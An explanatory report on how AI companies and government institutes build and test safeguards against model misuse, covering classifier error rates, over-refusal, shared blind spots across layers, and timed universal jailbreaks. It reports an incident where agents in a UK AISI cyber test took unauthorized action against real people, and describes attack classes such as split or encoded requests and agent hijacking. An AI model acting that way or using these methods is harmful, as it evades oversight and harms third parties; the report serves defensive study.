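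In the high-risk category, the same task can be a crime or legitimate professional work, depending on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed. The text of a request can't establish either fact, because a criminal can also claim to have permission. Even a perfect classifier would have to choose between refusing the professionals and helping some of the criminals, so better classifiers alone can't solve this problem. Information from outside the conversation can solve it, which is why Anthropic ties these abilities to access programmes for vetted users.

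The boundary between high and low risk is also hard to draw because it depends on whether other widely available models could find the flaw in question. A classifier has to estimate this from the request, often before anyone knows what flaws the software contains. The right answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. The jailbreak that Amazon researchers reported in June fell near this boundary.

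Biology and chemistry have similar problems. Timm and colleagues tried to write test requests with little or no legitimate use, and had two specialists rate each one. In chemistry and explosives, the specialists still partly disagreed about how harmful the requests were and whether they made technical sense. If experts with time to think don't always agree on examples meant to be clear, a classifier with a fraction of a second will sometimes misjudge ordinary traffic.

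### What more blocking costs

Blocking more requests when a safeguard is uncertain also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would stop 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones each day.

Both error rates look small, yet only about one blocked request in 500 is harmful, because harmless requests are far more common. The company can't ban everyone whose request it blocks, since it would lose hundreds of honest customers for each attacker. It also can't easily have people read 50,000 conversations a day. If it made the classifier strict enough to catch the one remaining harmful request, it might block many thousands more harmless ones.

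A second check can reduce false positives. If another classifier rereads only the blocked requests, again catching 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocking 1% of the harmless ones, the service blocks 98 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones. False positives fall a hundredfold, and the service misses one more harmful request. This calculation is optimistic because the second classifier will often wrongly block the same harmless requests as the first.

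Such designs have improved, according to Anthropic's published figures. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more computation, which made them hard to use in a product, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Their 2026 system flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long trial. At 10 million requests a day, refusals would fall from 38,000 to 5,000. When the researchers built both designs for comparison, the new one needed 3.5% as much computation as the older one.

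The new architecture accounts for only part of that drop in refusals. The researchers' rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, compared with 0.05% for the new one. Two of their intermediate designs refused just under 0.04%, but cost many times more to run. An average over all traffic also hides differences between users. Most users never ask about pathogens, so the average can be very low even if a biologist is refused every day. The probe on its own flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

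A classifier gives each request something like a score for how harmful it appears, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low enough that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. This blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin.

The margin catches some harmful requests that look only slightly suspicious. It also limits what an attacker gains from a weak jailbreak. A technique that makes a request seem a little more innocent than it is may get an answer the classifier would otherwise have blocked, but that answer will probably be harmless. Anthropic argues that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 were of this minor kind.

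For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It then retrained the cyber classifier in response to the Amazon report. The new version blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

At launch, Anthropic set such a wide margin in biology that it blocked almost all questions on the subject, including ones about lab results and symptoms. It defended this as a tradeoff that let it release the model weeks or months earlier for everyone else. The August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. For that update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, consulted outside experts and retrained the classifier, rather than only moving the threshold.

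Moving a classifier's threshold trades false positives against missed harmful requests, while a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic reports that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. But it published no miss rate alongside the 85% figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from a better classifier rather than a looser threshold. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

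### Blind spots that layers share

Several imperfect safeguards might be enough where one isn't. Suppose a system has three layers of safeguards and each misses 5% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

Now suppose that 2% of attacks exploit a blind spot common to all three layers. Each layer still misses 5% of attacks, so testing each one separately gives the same results as before. But at least 2% of attacks now get through all three, 160 times as many as before. Improving the layers without fixing the blind spot barely helps. Even if the developer halves each layer's miss rate to 2.5%, the system still lets through at least 2% of attacks. An attacker who discovers the blind spot will also start sending only attacks that exploit it.

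*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment, done long before language models, in which the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Classifiers that learned from similar text, or from each other's judgments, could easily fail on the same inputs too.

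*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the effect in systems that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them. The test used 560 actions that the checks should stop. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, both judges would have missed the same action in about 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2%. Yang also paired a judge with a list of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in text. The rules alone were less accurate than either judge, but the pair missed only 1.3% of the actions, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent.

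A layer's accuracy when tested alone was therefore a poor guide to its value in the system. Yang added rules for cloud computing that reduced the rule layer's own miss rate by about a fifth, but they caught nothing new when combined with any three of the judges. Nobody in this study was trying to evade the checks, but someone who knows the rules can phrase an action so that it matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed more than half of a set of actions from fields they weren't written for.

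Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards with quite different mechanisms around one model, using attackers who knew the defences. The safeguards still tended to fail on the same harmful requests. But much of this overlap can be explained by some requests being easy to get answered whatever the safeguard, rather than by a common flaw. Two runs of the same attack against the model with no safeguards also tended to succeed on the same requests, and the overlap between those runs was about as strong as the overlap between pairs of safeguards.

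A company that multiplies separate miss rates will underestimate its risk, whether the filters share a flaw or certain requests are hard for the model to refuse. The cause does affect the remedy, because replacing one filter with a different type will help in the first case but may do little in the second.

Adding layers also increases false positives, because a request must pass every layer to get an answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from the separate layers that their system would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the assembled system refused 83%. Few companies would deploy anything so strict, but extra layers reliably block more legitimate requests in other systems too, while their benefit depends on what the existing layers already catch.

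Developers can choose layers that complement each other. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers' judgments on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges and found less correlation between a probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. Pairing the probe with the larger separate classifier stopped more attacks than pairing the two separate classifiers, and used less compute. This supports the pairing of a probe and a language model in Fable 5's cyber safeguards. But the study's probe and classifiers learned from much the same material, so if the constitution failed to describe some kind of harm, they would probably all miss it. Account checks and later review of stored traffic may add more independence, because they use information that a classifier reading a single exchange doesn't have.

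### Weaknesses that already have fixes

FAR.AI says many of today's safeguard failures are avoidable. In the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 combinations of their jailbreak building blocks against four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology or cyberattack. They found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost of finding one differed more than a hundredfold between the weakest model and the strongest.

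FAR.AI concludes that the weaker models could have resisted every attack in the test, because the stronger ones did. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its summary for a general audience, states that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." The recommended measures are familiar: monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering both questions and answers in the context of the whole conversation, training the model to rank its developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of attacks instead of single ones. Progress can be quick where a developer makes the effort. The testers found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, although the newer model did no better in the other domains.

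For attacks that people already know, this is a convincing answer to the first problem described above, the gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers. It also applies to companies that have too few layers, but not to attackers who adapt. Timm and colleagues excluded every method that searches for weaknesses by repeatedly probing the target, and they note that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. They also chose test requests with as little legitimate use as possible, so the results are weak evidence about dual-use requests. The ranking didn't account for how many harmless requests each model refuses, and Fable 5, one of the two models that withstood the attacks, had an unusually wide safety margin at the time.

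FAR.AI wrote in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that there were "still no technical solutions to many of the problems we find". Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that safeguards "are not robust" and that researchers consistently find ways around them, but also that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. These statements are compatible because a developer may be able to fix every reported jailbreak and still have no way of knowing how many remain.

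A known fix also helps only if the developer applies it and users can't avoid it. When FAR.AI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for its *Security Stress Test*, a publicly known jailbreak for an older model worked unchanged. DeepSeek could train its next model to resist that jailbreak, but it can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

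## How do government institutes test a company's safeguards?

A developer can fix only the weaknesses it knows about, so several companies let government specialists look for more. The company and a government institute agree on what to test, and the company gives the institute's staff access to its systems. The testers attack the safeguards and privately report which attacks succeed. The company then fixes the weaknesses, and the testers attack again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025, give the fullest public descriptions of this work.

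### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

Many government tests of AI models measure capabilities rather than safeguards. A capability test shows how much a model could help an attacker if it had no safeguards. Refusals would hide that ability, so developers often give US CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A safeguard test shows how hard it is to get the same help from the version the public will use.

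The harm a jailbreak could do depends on how capable the model is, so the results of a safeguard test are hard to interpret without a capability test. For open-weight models, the capability test matters most because users can remove the safeguards. An institute can run this test without the developer's permission. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks and found them about as capable as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

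Safeguard testers also need an unguarded version of the model for comparison. Suppose a specialist scores the unguarded model's answer to a question about a pathogen at 80 out of 100. If a jailbreak gets a 75-point answer from the guarded model, the safeguards have failed on that question. If the answer scores only 20, the jailbreak got past the refusal but lost most of the useful content. Anthropic reports that unguarded, or "helpful-only", versions let the government testers score harmful answers more precisely.

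### Agreeing on what to test

The companies take part voluntarily. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now called US CAISI. NIST announced that the institute would suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Late that year, the two institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 model before release.

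Before testing starts, the institute and the company have to agree on which harms count and which attackers to worry about. Security specialists use the term "threat model" for a description of the likely attackers, their skills and their resources. A safeguard might reliably stop a biology student with one account and a free weekend, yet fail against a well-funded team that can spend months attacking it. Without a stated threat model, testers can't tell whether a successful attack is alarming or expected.

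OpenAI asked UK AISI to look for universal jailbreaks that would unlock help with biological misuse, as OpenAI's policies define it. The results therefore provide no evidence about other risks, such as cyberattacks. If OpenAI's policies allow some kind of biological information, a tester who obtains it has not found a jailbreak, even if the policy is too permissive.

The work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. ChatGPT Agent is a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. OpenAI deliberately didn't tie the testing to a single launch. Anthropic had been collaborating with the institutes for about a year when it published its account. Both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters described earlier, before and after deployment, on models including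 Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

### What the testers get to see

An ordinary user who sends a harmful request sees only a refusal or an answer. The government testers saw much more.

| Type of access | From OpenAI, to UK AISI | From Anthropic, to UK AISI and US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes of its safeguard systems | Early versions of its classifiers |
| Models without guardrails | Helpful-only versions with certain guardrails removed | Versions at several levels of protection, from none to full |
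| Internal documents | Policy guidance on biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known weaknesses, and detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests |
| Monitoring tools | The written reasoning of its internal safety monitors | Live classifier scores |

Classifier scores help testers find weaknesses faster. If two versions of a request are both blocked, an outsider can't tell which came closer to getting through. A tester who can see that the first scored 0.95 for harmfulness and the second 0.80 knows to develop the second. A monitoring model's reasoning is even more informative, because it can show what the model misinterpreted.

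OpenAI turned off some safeguards during the tests so that UK AISI could examine the others separately. In a layered system, a strong outer filter may hide a weak one behind it. OpenAI also disabled its account bans so the testers didn't have to start again each time they triggered one. The testers of Anthropic's safeguards could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then refine it against versions with progressively stronger defences.

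Real attackers don't have this access, and OpenAI points out that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for them to discover. Such a test therefore finds more weaknesses than an outsider would in the same time. But an outsider with more time or luck might still find them, and testing with inside knowledge gives the company a chance to fix them first.

### Attacks, reports and repairs

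UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI's staff sorted them by importance and met the testers about once a week. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product's code, while others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. UK AISI also found several universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems, partly by hand and partly with automated attacks. OpenAI kept these jailbreaks to test later versions.

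Some of the weaknesses were outside the classifiers. In certain configurations of the product, harmful content could enter or leave without triggering moderation. Even a perfect classifier can't block content that never reaches it, and testing the classifier alone would not have exposed the problem. UK AISI found it by testing the whole product as a user would encounter it.

Some versions of Anthropic's classifiers accepted false information that an attacker had placed in the conversation. Others missed disguised requests, or harmful material that an attacker had split into harmless-looking parts. The testers also built an automated system that improved attacks step by step, and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

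Anthropic patched the weakness involving false information. It could also have used a patch to block a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a form its classifiers didn't recognise, but the same design flaw might have allowed many similar attacks. Anthropic therefore restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. Four months later, Cunningham and colleagues described an "exchange" classifier, which reads questions and answers together and addresses a closely related problem.

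Retesting shows whether a repair stops only the reported attack or also its variations. OpenAI and UK AISI repeated the cycle of attack and repair for months. OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, a universal jailbreak of the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing it triggered many moderation flags. On the public service, those flags would probably have led to a ban before the attacker had finished.

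That is encouraging, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of flags or the hours UK AISI spent, so readers can't tell how much harder the attacks had become. The argument also assumes that bans work. An attacker with many accounts could spread the attempts among them, and OpenAI would have to recognise that the accounts were connected.

In June 2026, after a US government order had taken Claude Fable 5 offline, US CAISI researchers tested the model's safeguards before and after Anthropic repaired them by adding a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

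In July 2025, US CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an outsider take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. US CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of US CAISI reporting them. This was the quickest repair in the 2025 accounts, though the flaws were not jailbreaks.

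Ordinary software flaws like these often have a definite fix. A classifier that misses a certain kind of disguised request is harder to fix, because the developer has to retrain it on new examples and check that it catches variations without blocking too many harmless requests.

### What the public learns

The detailed reports stay private because they would help attackers. The public descriptions of what went wrong came from the companies whose products had failed the tests. The companies published these accounts in September 2025, and the institutes issued short statements directing readers to them. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to inform governments about the risks and help developers strengthen their systems. It also confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST confirmed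 that US CAISI's work had led to concrete security improvements.

Both companies concluded that deep access and long collaboration made the testing more effective. OpenAI wrote that continuing work can achieve more than a single evaluation before release. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the testers during critical periods, and found that they discovered more complex weaknesses as they learned how its systems worked. It also found that government specialists, who can look for subtle weaknesses that take technical knowledge to find, complemented the many varied reports from its public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

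These conclusions are based on the participants' experience, because nobody ran the same tests with less access for comparison. But they fit the findings of Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attackers beat most of the defences in their study.

### UK AISI's five steps

An institute can test only a few companies in depth, and developers do most safeguard testing themselves. In February 2025, UK AISI published a five-step method for them to follow, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It draws on UK AISI's tests of several companies' systems and comes with a template of questions for developers.

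1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns a rule for its users into a requirement for its safeguards. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with this model" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with this model". The developer should also name the attackers it is considering and any assumptions it makes.

2. **Plan the safeguards.** The developer lists everything it intends to use. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, prevent someone with access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep attackers away from the model altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time, for example through a process for retraining a classifier when a new jailbreak appears. The plan doesn't cover theft of the model itself.

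3. **Collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.** This can include red-teaming of the whole system or its parts, tests on existing sets of harmful prompts, and automated attacks. Outside specialists should either collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.

4. **Plan regular reassessments.** Safeguards that are strong enough at release may become inadequate when somebody invents a new jailbreak, so the developer needs to keep testing them.

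5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.** The developer writes a justification for believing that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. UK AISI recommends letting outsiders criticise this argument, and suggests publishing it with sensitive details removed.

The usefulness of the test depends largely on how the requirement in the first step is worded. No known safeguard could prevent all misuse, so every known safeguard would fail a requirement to do so. A developer might instead aim to stop anyone with an undergraduate biology degree and no experience of jailbreaking from getting usable weapons instructions within a month. Testers could then design an experiment to check whether the safeguards do this.

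Some kinds of evidence in the third step are also much stronger than others, and results on an existing set of prompts are among the weakest. A developer could complete all five steps with no stronger evidence than that. UK AISI sets no pass mark, and the developer writes its own requirements and decides whether it has met them.

### From red-teaming to a nuclear classifier

A private company has difficulty even defining harmful requests about nuclear weapons, because much of the information it would need is classified. Anthropic asked for help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, and then the two organisations built a safeguard together.

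NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, whose staff then turned the list into a classifier.

The partners could not easily test the classifier on real examples because NNSA had to keep some information secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels. They repeated this process to make the classifier more precise.

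In this preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons queries and had no false positives. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, according to Anthropic.

These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were weapons queries. The classifier had no false positives, so its overall error rate of 3.8% came entirely from missing 5.2% of the weapons queries, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

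False positives matter more in real use, where nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, for instance, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing the news. A separate system that reviews several flagged conversations together identified most of the context the classifier had missed and cleared those conversations.

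The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Their prompts are better evidence than the artificial ones because nobody wrote them to test the classifier. But red-teamers on a routine exercise may phrase things differently from someone trying to hide a weapons programme. Anthropic also published no detection or false-positive rate for real traffic. The company planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

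### What a government adds, and what it lacks

The nuclear project depended on knowledge that Anthropic could not have obtained by hiring more staff. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* likewise says that national-security testing in general needs expertise found only in government institutes and the agencies they work with. US CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified settings. Specialists from several agencies also contribute through its TRAINS Taskforce, a group that advises on AI and national security.

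Governments also gather intelligence on what criminals and hostile states are trying to do. This can help testers choose realistic attacks and correct a company's assumptions about who might misuse its model. Anthropic says both institutes challenged its assumptions and identified where its threat models needed more evidence.

A government institute doesn't sell models, so it has no commercial reason to want a good result, but it may still value its relationship with the company it is testing. UK AISI, for example, tests Google DeepMind's models and does research with the company, though Google DeepMind's William Isaac told Fortune (2025) that no money changes hands.

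Resources are a more obvious limitation. In-depth testing takes months of specialist work, and US CAISI has to do it on a small budget. Institutes also need secure facilities, especially to test dangerous abilities with the safeguards off. During a routine cyber test by UK AISI in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued an attack through other people's software, and tightened the security of its tests.

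Neither institute can require an American company to hand over a model under these agreements. In December 2025, for example, Google DeepMind agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models for 36 months, but DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is explicitly voluntary and not legally binding. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement that builds on two years of model testing and covers subjects such as monitoring models' reasoning and measuring AI's economic effects.

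On 5 May 2026, Microsoft announced agreements with both institutes. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists research on how well safeguards work as part of the partnership. With US CAISI, Microsoft plans to develop shared datasets and more repeatable ways to attack AI systems. The same day, US CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities and completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST didn't specify how many of these evaluations tested safeguards.

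### The US framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created another route for government testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

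Under the order, this cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The order also covers what a model can do and does not mention testing its safeguards. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, likewise described the resulting tests as measuring hacking capabilities. Such a test could show that a model needs strong safeguards without showing whether it has them.

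The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but declined to release it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

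Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people who had attended briefings, reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. The government would store the models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release. Such versions are more useful for judging safeguards, because developers often change the safeguards until late in the process. It is unclear from these details whether the reviewers will attack the safeguards.

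On 30 June, the day the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to its most significant new models and their safeguards. It said government testers could examine each independently before a broad release, working alongside Anthropic's technical staff. It also promised to notify the government when somebody discovers a serious jailbreak, and to share its new safeguards for testing.

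Anthropic also promised dedicated teams for joint research and a "significant" allocation of computing power, without giving an amount. UK AISI has shown that agents given more computing power can solve harder tasks, so a tester with too little may underestimate what a model can do. Automated attacks on safeguards also need computing power because they take many attempts. Anthropic made these promises voluntarily, and called for "strong regulation" that would apply the same rules to every leading developer. OpenAI has argued that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems and that Congress should strengthen US CAISI's role.

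### When a government stands in the way

In September 2026, UK AISI lost some of its access because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers before US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House wanted an American review first "because they're American companies", according to an explanation quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI.

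The Trump administration reversed its request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give UK AISI early access. But the episode showed that an institute with skilled staff and willing companies can still lose access if another government objects.

The European Union has stronger legal powers. Article 92 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose AI models and request access to them. The Commission can fine a company that refuses, though these powers don't guarantee the close cooperation between technical teams that OpenAI and Anthropic credit for their results.

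Other countries are still developing their methods. In June 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Microsoft agreed to work on ways to test models, including how safely they behave in different languages, as The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) reported. UK AISI has agreed to share evaluation practices and research findings with Australia's AI Safety Institute, and belongs to an international network that met in Seoul in July to continue drawing up common practices for testing AI.

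## How hard are the strongest safeguards to break?

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested, but its experts now need much longer to break the best-protected models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which covers results up to December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. In each case, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get help with biological misuse. Breaking the older model took about 10 minutes because a publicly known attack still worked on it, succeeding 98% of the time. Breaking the newer model took more than seven hours. The expert had to invent a more complicated attack, which succeeded 89% of the time.

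Seven hours is about 40 times as long as 10 minutes, but Xander Davies, who works on these tests at UK AISI, called attack time "a pretty rough metric" in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). These times are for specialists who attack models for a living, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Attack time also depends on which attacks are already known. The 10-minute attack used a method that somebody else had invented. If the seven-hour attack became public and the developer didn't fix it, breaking the newer model might also take minutes.

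UK AISI made three other comparisons, all of which show large differences between recent systems.

| What differs | Less resistant | More resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (both tested on biological misuse) | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Subject (same model) | 10 minutes for a subject other than biology | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Access | 20 minutes for an open-weight model | 5 hours for a well-defended closed model |

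Safeguards are stronger on some subjects than others, so readers can learn almost nothing about a new model's protection against bioweapons from news that someone got it to write something vile within minutes of its release. Some developers run extra classifiers that cover only biological misuse, and biology is also easier to protect because fewer of the dangerous requests have harmless uses. Protection can also be uneven within one subject. UK AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak.

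UK AISI found that more capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition on the security of AI agents. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. The attacks covered many kinds of misbehaviour, so this is not a measurement of biology safeguards in particular. But it fits UK AISI's other results, which include a tenfold gap between two recent models from different companies. That gap is hard to explain by intelligence, and Davies attributes it to how much each company has invested in classifiers and extra training.

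### Cyber safeguards in 2026

UK AISI's results for OpenAI's 2026 models concern hacking, an area that is harder to safeguard against misuse than biology. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent.

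OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. It added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and it estimates that the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

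These results don't mean that safeguards got weaker after the seven-hour test of 2025, because that test was about biology and the testers of GPT-5.6 could also see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' live verdicts. OpenAI reports that on a deliberately difficult set of examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases. An expert with inside access could evidently still find a way through the cyber safeguards in less than a working day.

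OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, or about 80 years of work for a single chip. It measured the results in completed hacking tasks because a real attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and blocking only some of them can still make the whole attack fail. On CyberGym, a set of tasks involving known software vulnerabilities, the best jailbreak from this search initially let the model complete 10% of the tasks with all the safeguards running, but that fell to zero after OpenAI added more protection.

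The zero applies only to that one jailbreak, which OpenAI already had when it built the extra protection. UK AISI's testers, working on the same family of models, kept finding others. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found before launch. Even after all this testing and repair, the people with the best record of breaking the safeguards still expected, as of July, to succeed again.

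The next generation did better, at least when OpenAI tested the model by itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by nearly four-fifths. The improvement matters more for Astra than it would have for earlier models because Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

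Part of a gap like this can come from the choice of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly on it. As a precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it hadn't used in Astra's training, so Astra couldn't do well on those just because it had trained against the same attacker. OpenAI also ran a separate test with attackers who adapt during a conversation. A model passes that test only if it gives no unsafe help in a given number of attempts, so passing gets harder as the number of attempts grows. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too.

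Both tests leave out the classifiers and other safeguards outside the model, which would stop some of the remaining attacks. So their results can't be compared with UK AISI's hours or with Gray Swan's figure for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What bounties and public challenges have found

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the longest public record of paid attacks. Invited red-teamers tested an early version for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic put a more usable version online and challenged the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four of them succeeded on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

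The 3,700 hours is the combined time of everyone who took part, about 11 hours each, and many of them were presumably trying the same things. The person who found the universal jailbreak cannot have spent more than about a week on it. The total shows how thoroughly people searched, while UK AISI's seven hours is the time one successful search took. A bounty that runs for 1,000 hours without a success therefore doesn't show that a talented attacker would need 1,000 hours.

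The 2026 version of the classifiers went through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight test questions, though Cunningham and colleagues reported one that worked on six. In February 2026, UK AISI researchers broke the deployed form of the classifiers with an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks.

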